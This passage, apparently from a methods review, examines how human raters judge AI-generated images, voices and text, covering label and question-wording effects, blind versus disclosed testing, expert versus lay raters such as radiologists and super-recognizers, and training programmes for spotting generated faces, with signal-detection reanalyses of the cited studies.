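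The ratings in *Humans versus AI* don't fully separate these possibilities. A painting's worth can reasonably depend on who made it, just as a handmade chair can be worth more than an identical one from a factory. Lower beauty ratings are harder to interpret, because people may have found the painting less beautiful or only been less willing to call it beautiful.

Expectations seem to change how people look at faces. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment in which researchers led viewers to expect generated faces. The expectation changed their eye movements more consistently than the faces' actual origin did, and it improved some of their classifications. But different eye movements don't show that viewers saw more flaws.

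A stronger test would use flaws the researchers added themselves. They could blur one earring in half of a set of portraits, label all the portraits "AI" for one group of raters but not for another, and ask everyone whether each portrait has a blurred earring. If the label raises d', raters are noticing more. If it only makes them readier to report a blur, whether or not there is one, the criterion will shift without a change in d'. If neither changes but the labelled portraits still get lower overall ratings, the label has probably affected approval.

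### What the question asks for

The wording of a question can change the rater's task as much as a label can. For example, most listeners would say that a genuine voicemail from a hoarse man on a bad line is not good quality, but that it could be a recording of a person. If asked "How natural does it sound?", they might disagree, because some would mark it down for the crackle and others would think that this is how a voicemail sounds.

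A clear but monotonous synthetic announcement could get the opposite ratings, high for quality and low for naturalness. Some listeners would still agree that it could be a person, since human announcers can sound bored too. The choice of question could therefore determine whether the voicemail or the announcement ranks higher. Cooper and colleagues add that ratings of naturalness may depend on how much listeners like the speaker, so a difference in these ratings between two systems with different voices may have little to do with the technology.

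Answering "yes" to "Could this be a recording of a person?" requires less evidence than answering "yes" to "Is this a recording of a person?" Suppose a cloned voice is indistinguishable from the original, and listeners know that 80% of the clips in the test are clones. The sensible answers are "yes, it could be" and "no, it probably isn't". The share of clones listeners expect affects their answer to the second question but hardly affects the first, so the proportions of "yes" answers to the two questions aren't comparable.

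Any question that mentions fakes gives listeners a reason to look for them. Groh and colleagues avoided this in one experiment by asking only what came to mind after each speech, then looking for signs of suspicion in the replies. With this method, people who have doubts but don't mention them appear to have none, which is also a drawback of the 41% figure for radiologists.

Researchers could measure the effect of wording by playing the same recordings to separate groups and changing only the question, as Girard and colleagues did with customer-service voices.

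### Blind or disclosed?

In a blind test, raters judge each item without knowing its origin. It is hard to test realism any other way, because a rater who knows that a portrait is generated can no longer report whether it would have fooled them and can only guess whether it would fool someone else. Telling raters that some of the items are generated, without saying which, reveals much less but still makes them more suspicious.

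The main objection to blind testing is that many audiences will know the media's origin. People who use a navigation app, for example, know that its voice is synthetic. Blind ratings could mislead a restaurant that plans to label its generated menu pictures, since Califano and Spence's results suggest that much of the pictures' appeal may depend on diners not knowing they are generated. Cooper and colleagues argue that an evaluation should reflect how people will use a system, which supports telling raters the origin in such cases.

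But disclosure may not matter if the researchers only want to know which generator is best. If a label lowers every generator's rating by half a point, the blind test still gives the right order. The order changes only if the label lowers some generators' ratings more than others. For example, one generator's pictures might be striking at first glance but full of small errors that raters find only when a label makes them look closely. That generator's lead in a blind test would disappear once its pictures were used with a label.

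Blind raters also form beliefs about origin. Makowski and colleagues' participants saw no labels but still judged many real faces to be fake. If raters suspect that an item is AI-generated and dislike AI, their blind ratings of quality may partly reflect their guesses. Researchers can ask about those guesses, but should wait until all the ratings are complete, because the question would make raters suspicious of the remaining items.

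When both questions matter, researchers can randomly give half of the raters accurate labels and leave the other half blind. The blind ratings show how the items compare on what people see and hear, and the difference between the groups shows how much disclosure lowers each generator's ratings. This design doesn't require lying to raters. Putting false labels on some items, as Bellaiche and colleagues did, also shows how people would rate the same picture if they thought a person had made it, but researchers then have to tell raters the truth afterwards.

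## Do professionals judge realism better than lay raters?

A portrait photographer, a dermatologist and a hobbyist who generates pictures might all realise that the portrait of the woman at the window isn't a photograph, but each would probably notice something different. The photographer may see that the brightest side of her face is turned away from the window, and the dermatologist that the skin around her nose has no pores. The hobbyist may look at the earring first, having seen dozens of earrings merge into hair.

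A paper could describe any of the three as an "expert rater". Studies that compare experts with lay raters therefore often test different abilities, which may be one reason their results conflict.

### Three kinds of expertise

Subject knowledge, or familiarity with what an item depicts, helps raters notice errors in content, such as a vein that starts nowhere or a uniform with the wrong buttons. It doesn't help when only the texture is wrong.

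Professionals with craft skill know how to make the medium they are judging. Photographers know how light, lenses and focus behave, and sound engineers know how a room changes the sound of a voice, so they can notice shadows or echoes that don't fit the scene. But a professional retoucher has also seen many real photographs with poreless skin, and may accept it in a portrait where a layperson would find it suspicious.

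Familiarity with generators means knowing the usual faults and patterns in their output, which requires no knowledge of anatomy or photography. But these clues go out of date, as happened when readers in Zhao and colleagues' study kept relying on length to pick out GPT-5's answers.

Skill at diagnosing disease need not make a doctor good at recognizing generated scans. Radiologists learn to disregard marks left by the scanner or by a patient who moved. This habit can lead them to overlook an odd grain in the image, which may be the best sign that a scan is generated. And if a generator was trained only on scans of healthy people, its scans contain no disease for the radiologist to judge.

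### Early tests with CT and retinal images

Park, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN on 11,755 normal CT scans of the chest and abdomen. Ten radiologists then judged 300 single slices, half of them generated, with no time limit. Nobody had picked out the best generated slices beforehand. The radiologists correctly classified 66.8% of the real slices and 51.9% of the generated ones, or 59.4% overall.

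The radiologists identified 51.9% of the generated slices as generated but also called 33.2% of the real slices generated. Their d' was about 0.48, which is weak but well above zero. Park and colleagues conclude that the generated images are indistinguishable from real ones because 51.9% does not differ significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. However, 50% is the wrong comparison because someone guessing with the same bias towards answering "real" would have detected only about a third of the generated slices.

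The radiologists did best where the chest meets the abdomen, detecting 77.0% of the generated slices there. Two of the researchers examined the 24 generated slices that most of the radiologists had detected. The most common fault was misshapen blood vessels, especially in the liver, followed by distorted organs such as the stomach. Noticing such faults requires knowing what the organs normally look like, so subject knowledge probably helped, though only on some slices.

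More years of practice made no clear difference:

| Experience | Radiologists | Average accuracy | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 4 | 58.0% | 48.3% to 66.0% |
| 5 to 10 years | 4 | 60.5% | 43.7% to 73.0% |
| Over 10 years | 2 | 59.8% | 54.3% and 65.3% |

The two most senior radiologists detected significantly fewer generated slices than the middle group (47.3% compared with 55.7%), but they also mislabeled fewer real slices as generated. Because d' comes to about 0.5 for both groups, the senior pair were about as good at telling the slices apart, but more inclined to call a slice real.

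A study of retinal photographs from the same hospital in Seoul had more readers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing realistic high-resolution retina image by style-based generative adversarial network*, showed 40 ophthalmologists 50 real and 50 generated images without telling them how many were real. Their average accuracy was 54.0%. They recognised 71.1% of the real photographs but detected only 36.9% of the generated ones.

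### "No significant difference" among a few readers

The CT study's data are compatible with experience making no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large difference. The non-significant result therefore doesn't show that experience doesn't matter.

The radiologists in the middle group scored between 43.7% and 73.0%, so individuals differed far more than the groups did. The standard deviation of scores within groups was about 10 percentage points. The two most senior radiologists scored 1.8 points higher than the four most junior. If these six people are a sample of radiologists in general, the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points, so radiologists with more than ten years' experience could be anywhere from 18 points worse than beginners to 22 points better.

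The published margins look much tighter. Park and colleagues give a range of 55.5% to 64.1% for the senior pair, which is hardly wider than if the pair's 600 answers had come from 600 different people. The range therefore describes how well these two radiologists would do on more slices of the same sort, and reflects very little of the variation between radiologists.

To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers need to decide in advance how big a difference would matter, then show that the whole margin of error around the measured difference falls within that limit. If they chose a limit of five points and individual scores varied as much as in the CT study, they would need about 31 readers in each group, even if the two averages were identical.

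Readers can also overlook a difference that a study did find. The retinal paper's main text reports no significant difference by experience or specialty, but its tables show that retina specialists were right 62% of the time, residents (doctors still in specialist training) 51%, and ophthalmologists with other specialties 48%. The difference between retina specialists and residents has a p-value of 0.03, which is modest evidence because Kim and colleagues compared several groups with the residents. The ophthalmologists with other specialties had more experience than the residents but did no better, so the advantage was specific to doctors who regularly look at retinas.

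### Specialists in the relevant field

In a larger study, *Real or not real?* (*Clinical Radiology*, 2026), Cronshaw and Williams found the same pattern. They gave 182 radiologists an online test with 20 generated images and 10 real ones. According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, they made the fakes by adapting Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator from 2022, with only 20 to 30 reference images for each type of scan or part of the body.

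According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*, the radiologists detected 75.0% of the generated images and recognised 83.4% of the real ones. Neither years of experience (p = 0.57) nor familiarity with AI (p = 0.37) made a significant difference. With this many people, a correlation as weak as 0.15 would usually be significant, so this is much better evidence against a strong effect of experience than the CT study.

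Radiologists were more accurate on images from their own specialty, at 80.7% compared with 76.9% on other images (p = 0.012), or about one extra correct answer in 26. The comparison is fair only if the images inside and outside their specialties were equally hard. Radiologists judged 91% of the X-rays correctly but only 70% of the CT images, so the advantage could arise just because the images in their specialties included more X-rays.

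AuntMinnie also reports that the differences between types of scan were not significant, but it gives a p-value of 0.015 for them, almost the same as the p-value for the specialists' advantage. Either one of the figures is a misprint or the researchers used different thresholds.

Detection rates varied widely between images. Only 24% of the radiologists detected the most convincing fake, a head CT scan, while 43% and 59% detected the next two, which were also head CTs. With only 20 generated images, replacing two or three could change the overall detection rate by more than the specialists' advantage.

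Musculoskeletal radiologists had a similar advantage in the 2026 *Radiology* study, so three studies have found this pattern. Professionals seem to do slightly better when they know the depicted body part well, but not when they have just worked for longer.

Skin images may be an exception. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked for generated images among four pictures of vitiligo, a condition that leaves pale patches on the skin. Only one was generated, but the dermatologists didn't know how many were. Residents detected it more often than senior dermatologists and leading specialists did. After learning which picture was generated, the senior dermatologists could point to specific biological inconsistencies in it, while the residents had mostly relied on intuition.

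The senior dermatologists evidently had the subject knowledge they needed but didn't use it to judge whether the picture was genuine, perhaps because clinical work gives them no practice in doubting photographs. But the test had only one generated image, so the result could reflect something peculiar to that picture.

The generator can affect judgments of realism more than the rater's experience does. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* asked gastroenterologists to label pictures of polyps as real, augmented (altered by software) or synthetic. Experience made little difference to their labels. They recognised nearly all the pictures from CycleGAN, an older generator, as synthetic, but labelled more than three quarters of those from diffusion models as real or augmented.

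In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists detected 45.0% of the chest X-rays generated by newer GPT and Gemini image models and recognised 92.4% of the real ones. The table compares this result with the three other medical tests that give both rates. The d' and c values were calculated from the published percentages.

| Test | Readers | Generated images detected | Real images recognised | d' | c |
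|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices, 2021 | 10 | 51.9% | 66.8% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Retinal photographs, 2022 | 40 | 36.9% | 71.1% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Mixed scans, 2026 | 182 | 75.0% | 83.4% | 1.64 | 0.15 |
| Chest X-rays, 2026 | – | 45.0% | 92.4% | 1.31 | 0.78 |

Doctors were biased towards answering "real" in all four tests. The bias was strongest for the chest X-rays, even though four fifths of the answers in that test were about generated images. It mostly explains the low detection rate there, since the radiologists' sensitivity was far higher than in the two older studies.

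None of these tests includes lay raters. They show which doctors do better than other doctors, but not whether, or by how much, doctors would do better than patients judging the same scans.

### Photographers, designers and other visual professionals

Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, compared professionals with other people. They counted 71 of their 161 participants as visual professionals because they had reported formal education or at least two years' work in a field such as photography, film, graphic design or advertising. This broad definition of craft skill groups a portrait photographer with someone who has spent two years in an advertising office.

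All participants saw eight human-made stock images and 24 images generated by Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Firefly in March 2024. The researchers used the same descriptions to search for the stock images and to prompt the generators. For each image, participants said whether they thought it was made with AI, then rated its realism and credibility from 1 to 5.

| | Professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|
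| Generated images detected | 62.1% | 60.3% |
| Human-made images recognised | 82.6% | 74.9% |
| d' | 1.25 | 0.93 |

The professionals did better than lay raters mainly because they more often judged genuine images to be real. They may have done so because they knew that a real photograph can have perfect lighting or a strangely blurred background.

Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues didn't test whether these gaps could be due to chance. The gap for generated images could easily be due to chance, even if all 3,864 answers were independent. The gap of almost eight points for human-made images is harder to attribute to chance, but it is based on only eight images. If two of them were in a style that designers know well, that could explain much of the gap.

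Professionals also gave significantly higher realism ratings than lay raters (p = 0.004), by about the same margin for generated and human-made images. They were, if anything, better at recognising where images came from, yet they rated the generated ones as more realistic than lay raters did. They may have taken "realistic" to describe how well an image was made. For the same images, a panel of professionals would have given every generator in this study higher scores than a lay panel would.

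However, the published averages contain errors. For generated images, the paper gives an average realism rating of 3.5 for professionals, 3.3 for the others and 3.58 overall, but an overall average can't be higher than both group averages. The credibility ratings have the same problem. The paper also reports that professional background changed how much more credible human-made images seemed than generated ones, but this result (p = 0.021) didn't meet the researchers' own significance threshold of 0.005. The credibility results are therefore too uncertain to support a conclusion about professionals.

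### Knowing the poem

Subject knowledge should matter most when an item can look convincing and still be wrong. *TangPoetryBench* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of 1,280 generated illustrations of classical Chinese poems. One of the poems mentions the moon over a frontier pass and an army that hasn't come home. A generator turned it into a polished, attractive landscape with no sign of the war, and a rater who doesn't know the poem might find nothing wrong with it.

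Before scoring an illustration, raters saw it with four poems and had to choose the one it illustrated. Experts chose correctly 82.7% of the time and crowd workers 75.0%. Since a guess would be right a quarter of the time, these figures correspond to experts recognising about 77% of the poems, crowd workers recognising about 67%, and both groups guessing the rest.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity with the poems. But the study used only five experts, defined as native speakers with a master's degree or higher who had helped design the scoring guide. They may have benefited from knowing the task as well as the poetry. On the other hand, the researchers screened out raters who did badly at choosing poems, which probably raised the crowd workers' average. Everyone could also read a modern Chinese paraphrase of each poem, so crowd workers needed less knowledge.

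Choosing the right poem measures a picture's recognisability, not its realism or even its quality. An illustration's recognisability correlated only weakly with its quality score (0.23). Pictures by Seedream, one of the four generators, were the easiest to match with their poems but ranked third for quality. The 7.7-point gap shows that the experts were better at matching pictures with poems, but not whether their quality scores were more accurate.

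The mix of raters also affects the scores of individual pictures. The five experts supplied 664 of the 1,527 ratings, and 1,050 of the 1,280 pictures received only one rating, from either an expert or a crowd worker. If the experts were stricter, some pictures scored lower just because an expert rated them. This matters less for each generator's average, which covers 320 pictures.

### Knowing the object

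People can also gain subject knowledge from using something every day. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group discussed pictures of two objects from its own culture and said what a good picture of each had to show. The researchers turned the answers into checklists.

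The checklist for a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally in front of the body, requires a long, straight stick with white sections and no crooked handle. A cane with a crooked handle is a walking stick, which sighted people use. Almost any rater could take a generated picture of a walking stick for a photograph, but it would still be useless as a picture of a guide cane.

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own checklists, which show how an outsider can misread an object. Its checklist for a braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading notes by touch, required a screen. Many of these devices have none, since their users couldn't see it. The checklist for the guide cane required a red band near the bottom, but participants explained that red tape often means the user is deaf as well as blind, so a picture without it may be correct. For the mridangam,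 a South Indian drum, the model left out the black circle on each drumhead that gives the instrument its tone.

A good checklist might let outsiders use insiders' knowledge. Johnson and colleagues also tested this with GPT-4o, having it apply the communities' checklists to 300 new pictures. Its judgments matched those of the researchers who had led the workshops for 78% to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object. However, it accepted 17% of the pictures of the chundan vallam, a racing boat from Kerala, while the researcher who knew the boats accepted none. It was nearly always right about whether a cane was white, but its answers about whether braille dots formed valid characters agreed with the researcher's only 39% of the time. A checklist doesn't help much if applying it takes the same knowledge as writing it. Lay people might do better than the model, but Johnson and colleagues also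 point to earlier studies in which crowd workers lacked the cultural knowledge for such tasks, even with reference images.

Insiders don't always agree either. Participants disagreed on a third of the workshop pictures, and on 63% of those showing pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu. The researchers left contested features out of the checklists, so the checklists overstate how much participants agreed. Some of the criteria also reflect preferences rather than facts alone. Braille notetakers can have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants preferred pictures with braille keyboards, which an outsider couldn't infer from factual knowledge.

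### Text and translation

The clearest evidence that familiarity with generators helps people recognize their output comes from a study of writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had people label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These five had received no special training or feedback. They relied on words that language models overuse and on qualities such as formality and lack of originality.

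A majority vote overstates how accurate the individual voters are. If five people were each right 90% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. Even so, 299 correct answers out of 300 would be hard to get unless most of the five were very good. The words that models favour will also become less useful as clues when models change, so the five might not do as well with a newer model.

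Familiarity with AI helped these readers a lot but didn't help Cronshaw and Williams's radiologists, perhaps because the readers had spent their time with the kind of text they were judging. The radiologists had rated their own familiarity with AI in general, and someone can use a chatbot every day without ever seeing a generated CT scan.

Professional translators and crowd workers can disagree about which translation system is best. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professionals mark the errors in machine and human translations from a 2020 competition while viewing the whole document. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and the professionals clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

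The translators probably noticed errors that the crowd workers missed, such as a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. The task may also explain part of the difference, because marking errors one by one makes people read more closely than giving an overall score does. Although the systems in that competition are long out of date, the problem remains. As translations become more fluent, readers have fewer surface clues to a wrong meaning and depend more on knowing both languages.

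### Whose judgment should count?

The best argument for professional raters is that people can't report errors they don't notice. Suppose a publisher wants generated CT images for an anatomy textbook. Lay raters might find a liver with misplaced veins entirely realistic, and students would then learn the wrong anatomy from it. Asking a thousand lay raters instead of fifty wouldn't help, because they would all miss the same error. (Whether doctors could use such an image for diagnosis is a further question, which neither group's realism ratings would answer.)

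A professional's judgment is a poor guide to what other people will believe. If a bank wants to know how many of its customers would mistake a cloned voice for a real employee's, a panel of sound engineers could underestimate the danger. Experts may also mark an item down for faults that its audience will never notice, such as a slightly wrong shadow in a picture on a menu.

Ordinary viewers also differ from one another, though. In Kim and Kim's portrait study, people in their sixties were more than 20 points less accurate than people in their twenties. That difference is several times larger than the gap between visual professionals and others, or between relevant specialists and other radiologists. A bank with mostly elderly customers would learn little from a lay panel of students, and the students' age could skew the results more than using professionals would.

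It therefore makes sense to choose raters to suit the claim being tested. If the claim is that viewers will take a picture for a photograph, the raters should resemble those viewers. If the claim is that the picture shows a guide cane or a liver correctly, the raters should know guide canes or livers. When both claims matter, the two groups' ratings should stay separate. If five experts give a picture a 2 because of a serious error and 45 lay raters give it a 4, the combined average is 3.8, which barely reflects the error.

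Even when the audience is the general public, the most perceptive viewers' judgment can matter more than the average viewer's. Suppose only one person in a hundred could tell that a news picture was generated. If 500 people see it, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them will recognise it as generated and can warn the others. The chance of it being recognised falls to 1% if a fraudster sends the same picture to just one person.

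## Can better raters be selected or trained?

A person's job only roughly predicts whether they will notice that a picture was generated. Researchers who want perceptive raters can instead test people and keep those who do well, or teach people the skill, whatever their job.

Researchers studying generated faces often recruit super-recognizers, people with an exceptional ability to remember and match faces. They make up 1–2% of the population, according to BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not*. This ability may not make them better raters, because recognizing a face seen before is a different task from detecting a generated one. Researchers also disagree about who counts as a super-recognizer. Bate, Portch and Mestry (2021), in *When two fields collide*, argue that inconsistent definitions and tests are holding the field back.

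### Five minutes of training

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared super-recognizers, who had scored at least two standard deviations above average on three face tests, with paid online participants and with unpaid volunteers who had ordinary scores on such tests. In one task, participants saw 80 real and 80 generated faces one at a time and had 10 seconds to call each "real" or "not real". In the other, a two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) task, different participants saw a real face beside a generated one of the same apparent gender and ethnicity and picked the one that wasn't real.

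Other groups of super-recognizers and online participants did the same tasks after about five minutes of training. In the training, they saw six generated faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged 10 practice faces, learning after each whether they were right, and looked at the faults again.

The table shows the results. The rates for real faces come from Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*.

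| Group | Generated faces detected | Real faces called generated | d', single faces | c | Pairs correct | d', pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 39% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Online controls, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | 0.34 | 42% | −0.32 |
| Volunteer controls, untrained | 30% | – | −0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | −0.31 |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% | 0.58 |
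| Online controls, trained | 51% | 49% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% | −0.09 |

Without training, super-recognizers performed at chance. Both control groups did worse than chance, as in earlier studies of hyperrealism. With training, super-recognizers did clearly better than chance, and the online controls improved to about chance.

The trained controls' d' of −0.07 in the single-face task is almost certainly a misprint for +0.07. They labeled generated faces as generated slightly more often than they did real faces, and the paper's significance tests are consistent only with a positive value. If so, training raised d' by 0.71 for super-recognizers and 0.56 for online controls.

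Because of these gains, Gray and colleagues think that super-recognizers' advantage comes from cues other than faults such as odd teeth and hairlines. If super-recognizers had already been noticing these faults, pointing them out should have helped them less than it helped other people. It helped them at least as much, although the margin of error allows for a gain about 0.1 smaller. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since super-recognizers could also have known some of the faults and learned the rest more quickly.

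The 2AFC results show that the gains weren't just a change in how readily people answered "not real", although the gains were smaller there, at 0.39 and 0.23. It is harder to rule out that training simply made people more patient. Trained super-recognizers spent 4.3 seconds on each single face, compared with 2.2 seconds for untrained ones. Slowness alone doesn't seem to help, because the untrained volunteers took as long as the untrained super-recognizers and still did worse than chance. But no group received a dummy training that only encouraged people to look carefully.

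Gray and colleagues also recruited the trained and untrained groups separately, so nobody took the test both before and after training. Comparing the groups can give an estimate of the average gain if the groups were alike, but it can't show how many people improved.

### What super-recognizers notice

*Too good to be true*, a later study by Dunn, White and colleagues in the *British Journal of Psychology*, looked for the cue directly. It tested 36 super-recognizers and 89 motivated controls with above-average face skills. Dolan (2026) reports in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* that participants judged 200 White faces, half of them generated. Super-recognizers were right 57.3% of the time and controls 50.7%.

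Neural networks trained to identify people can place each face in a "face-space", where similar faces lie close together and an average face lies near the centre. The generated faces lay closer to the centre than the real ones. Super-recognizers were more likely to call a face generated the closer it was to the centre, but controls did not show this pattern. This fits the clue from the earlier experiments, because an ordinary face has no visible fault that a trainer could point out.

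But face recognition ability is a weak way to pick good raters. With the reported effect size of 0.55, a randomly chosen super-recognizer would outscore a randomly chosen control only about 65% of the time. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), from Dunn's university, UNSW, says that some controls outperformed super-recognizers. The super-recognizers' lead also depends on the comparison group. They outscored a more typical sample by 15 points, but the motivated controls outscored that sample too, by about eight points, which is more than the super-recognizers' lead over the motivated controls.

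Super-recognizers were also more confident when they were right, which wasn't true of controls, so researchers could give super-recognizers' confident answers more weight. Combining the answers of eight super-recognizers improved accuracy, but combining controls' answers didn't, because averaging can only strengthen a signal that individual answers already contain.

Selecting people who are good at detecting generated faces, whatever their memory for faces, would be more direct, but it requires a long test. If someone guesses on 20 faces, their score will typically be about 11 percentage points above or below 50%, more than the gap between Dunn and colleagues' two groups. Even with 100 faces, the typical error is five points.

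### Training people to use a first impression

The same idea led to a different kind of training in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), which directed people's attention to overall qualities of a face without telling them how to use them. The University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* lists six: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness.

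All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't trained with, their average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best were almost perfect. Accuracy can't nearly double if it starts much above 50%, so participants must have averaged around chance or below it before training. People who start below chance, as Miller and colleagues' raters did, can improve a lot just by reversing how they interpret a cue. That alone wouldn't produce near-perfect scores, so these participants probably also learned to see the qualities more clearly. Results from a separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice didn't explain the gains. An online version of the training also worked.

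DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute training programme, uses similar cues but explains them. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes its three parts. Trainees learn that a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is more likely to be generated and a memorable one more likely to be real. They also learn to use neglected cues, such as a highly polished image, and to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help distinguish these faces from real ones.

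"Memorable" here must mean that a face seems memorable. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) found in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* that people recognised generated faces more accurately than real ones in a memory test.

The programme's developers tested it in four experiments with 661 people, reported in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*. Untrained participants did worse than chance and trained ones did better than chance. Those who took a shortened version still did better than chance when retested 20 days later.

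### The intelligence analysts

Professionals may have more reason than paid volunteers to learn to spot generated images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* tested 32 US government analysts, who made 2,544 judgments. An expert gave them a 30-minute session on faults in anatomy, style, function, physics and cultural detail. The test images were made by diffusion models such as Midjourney and ranged from portraits to candid group shots. Most were paired with a photograph that had a similar subject and pose.

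The design was counterbalanced. Analysts in the AB group judged 40 images from set A before the training and 40 from set B afterwards, while those in the BA group judged set B first. The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall, from a baseline of 72%, and by 14.2 points on real images. Detection of generated images rose by only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Sensitivity (d') rose by 0.36.

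These results don't fit together. From the definitions of d' and c,

z(accuracy on real images) = d'/2 + c

z(accuracy on generated images) = d'/2 − c

With the small, nonsignificant shift of 0.12 towards "generated", the first sum rises by 0.18 − 0.12 = 0.06, which adds about 2 points of accuracy on real images. The second rises by 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, which adds about 8 points on generated images. Gains of 14.2 points on real images and 4 on generated ones would have moved the criterion towards "real". The paper doesn't explain the conflict.

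The likely cause is that the paper miscalculates the gain from training. Its gains of 9 and 14.2 points are differences between the two groups' changes in accuracy, when it should have averaged those changes. Suppose training adds T points to everyone's accuracy, and set A is D points easier than set B. The AB group moves to the harder set, so its accuracy changes by T − D, and the BA group moves to the easier set, so its accuracy changes by T + D. The average of the two changes is T, the effect of training, while their difference is 2D, which doesn't depend on training. The table shows both calculations, using the paper's rounded regression results.

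| Images | Change, AB group | Change, BA group | Difference (published gain) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1 | +10 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Real | −4 | +10 | 14 | 3 |
| Generated | +6 | +10 | 4 | 8 |

The averages in the last column agree well with the changes in d' and c, and with other figures in the paper. Analysts with no forensic experience, less than a year of it and more than a year gained 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points respectively. Each group made up about a third of the sample, so the overall gain must be around 5.5 points, not 9. For portraits, the paper reports a gain of 39.8 points from a baseline of 69.3%, which would put accuracy at an impossible 109%.

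The training session still seems to have worked, since an increase in d' of 0.36 would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). But the analysts mainly got better at detecting generated images, not at recognising real ones. Some of the improvement may also come from having already judged 40 images, which the study couldn't test because it had no untrained group. The 72% baseline is for the AB group alone, and the BA group started at about 68%.

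### Do trained raters distrust real pictures?

A rater who has just seen dozens of faults may start finding them in real photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training* cites an earlier experiment in which training raised the detection of generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered accuracy on real faces by 5. It says Gray and colleagues' training had the same drawback, but their results hardly show it. The share of real faces called generated fell from 39% to 37% for super-recognizers and rose from 46% to 49% for online controls.

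Their criterion nevertheless shifted by about 0.34 towards "generated" in both groups. In the formula for real images, higher sensitivity can offset this shift. Among super-recognizers, c fell by 0.34 but half of d' rose by 0.36, so accuracy on real faces barely changed. Because a shift in criterion after training doesn't mean that raters reject more real images, researchers have to report accuracy on those images separately.

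*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or one of five short lessons: written tips, the same tips with pictures, a fault-finding game, practice with feedback, or an explanation of how image generators work. The best raised detection of generated images by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real ones. The University of Southampton likewise reports fewer false alarms after DISCERN-AI. Whether training makes people distrust real images therefore depends on the lesson.

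Even if training does not make raters more suspicious, their judgments can still be unreliable outside the test. On a website, five of every 100 profile pictures might be generated. If Gray and colleagues' trained super-recognizers judged those 100 pictures as they did the ones in the experiment, they would correctly flag about three generated pictures and wrongly flag about 35 photographs.

### Perception or one generation's faults?

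The 20-day result shows that people can remember what they learned, but not that the lesson works on pictures from another generator, because DISCERN-AI's tests used only StyleGAN2 faces. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, and Dawel and colleagues' training has so far been tested on StyleGAN faces too. These are all GANs, whereas many newer image generators are diffusion models. The volunteers in the 2025 portrait study did far better with newer generators, so results with StyleGAN faces are weak evidence of how hard newer portraits are to detect.

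Training people to spot rendering faults is especially likely to go out of date. Gray and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with morphed passport photographs, which blend the faces of different people. In the first, the pictures had blurred hair and jawlines, and training helped. In the second, other researchers removed those faults and taught people to look for subtler signs such as smooth skin, but the training had no detectable effect.

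The training lessons disagree about what to look for. Geissler and colleagues tell people that shiny skin suggests a fake, while DISCERN-AI tells them to ignore smooth skin. Both could be right for the pictures they were based on. Geissler and colleagues' pictures came from generators such as DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, and a rater who learned from one set could look for the wrong thing in the other.

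Dawel and colleagues expect overall impressions to be more durable, because they think generators inherently tend to produce typical faces. That is plausible when the request doesn't specify a face, but it may not hold when a user asks for a man with a crooked nose and one drooping eyelid, or picks the most distinctive of 50 results. A convincing test would train people on one kind of generator and test them on several others, including some released after the training. The analysts' lesson covered several diffusion models and many kinds of scene, which should make it less specific, but their test images came from the same generation of models.

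### Attention checks and exclusions

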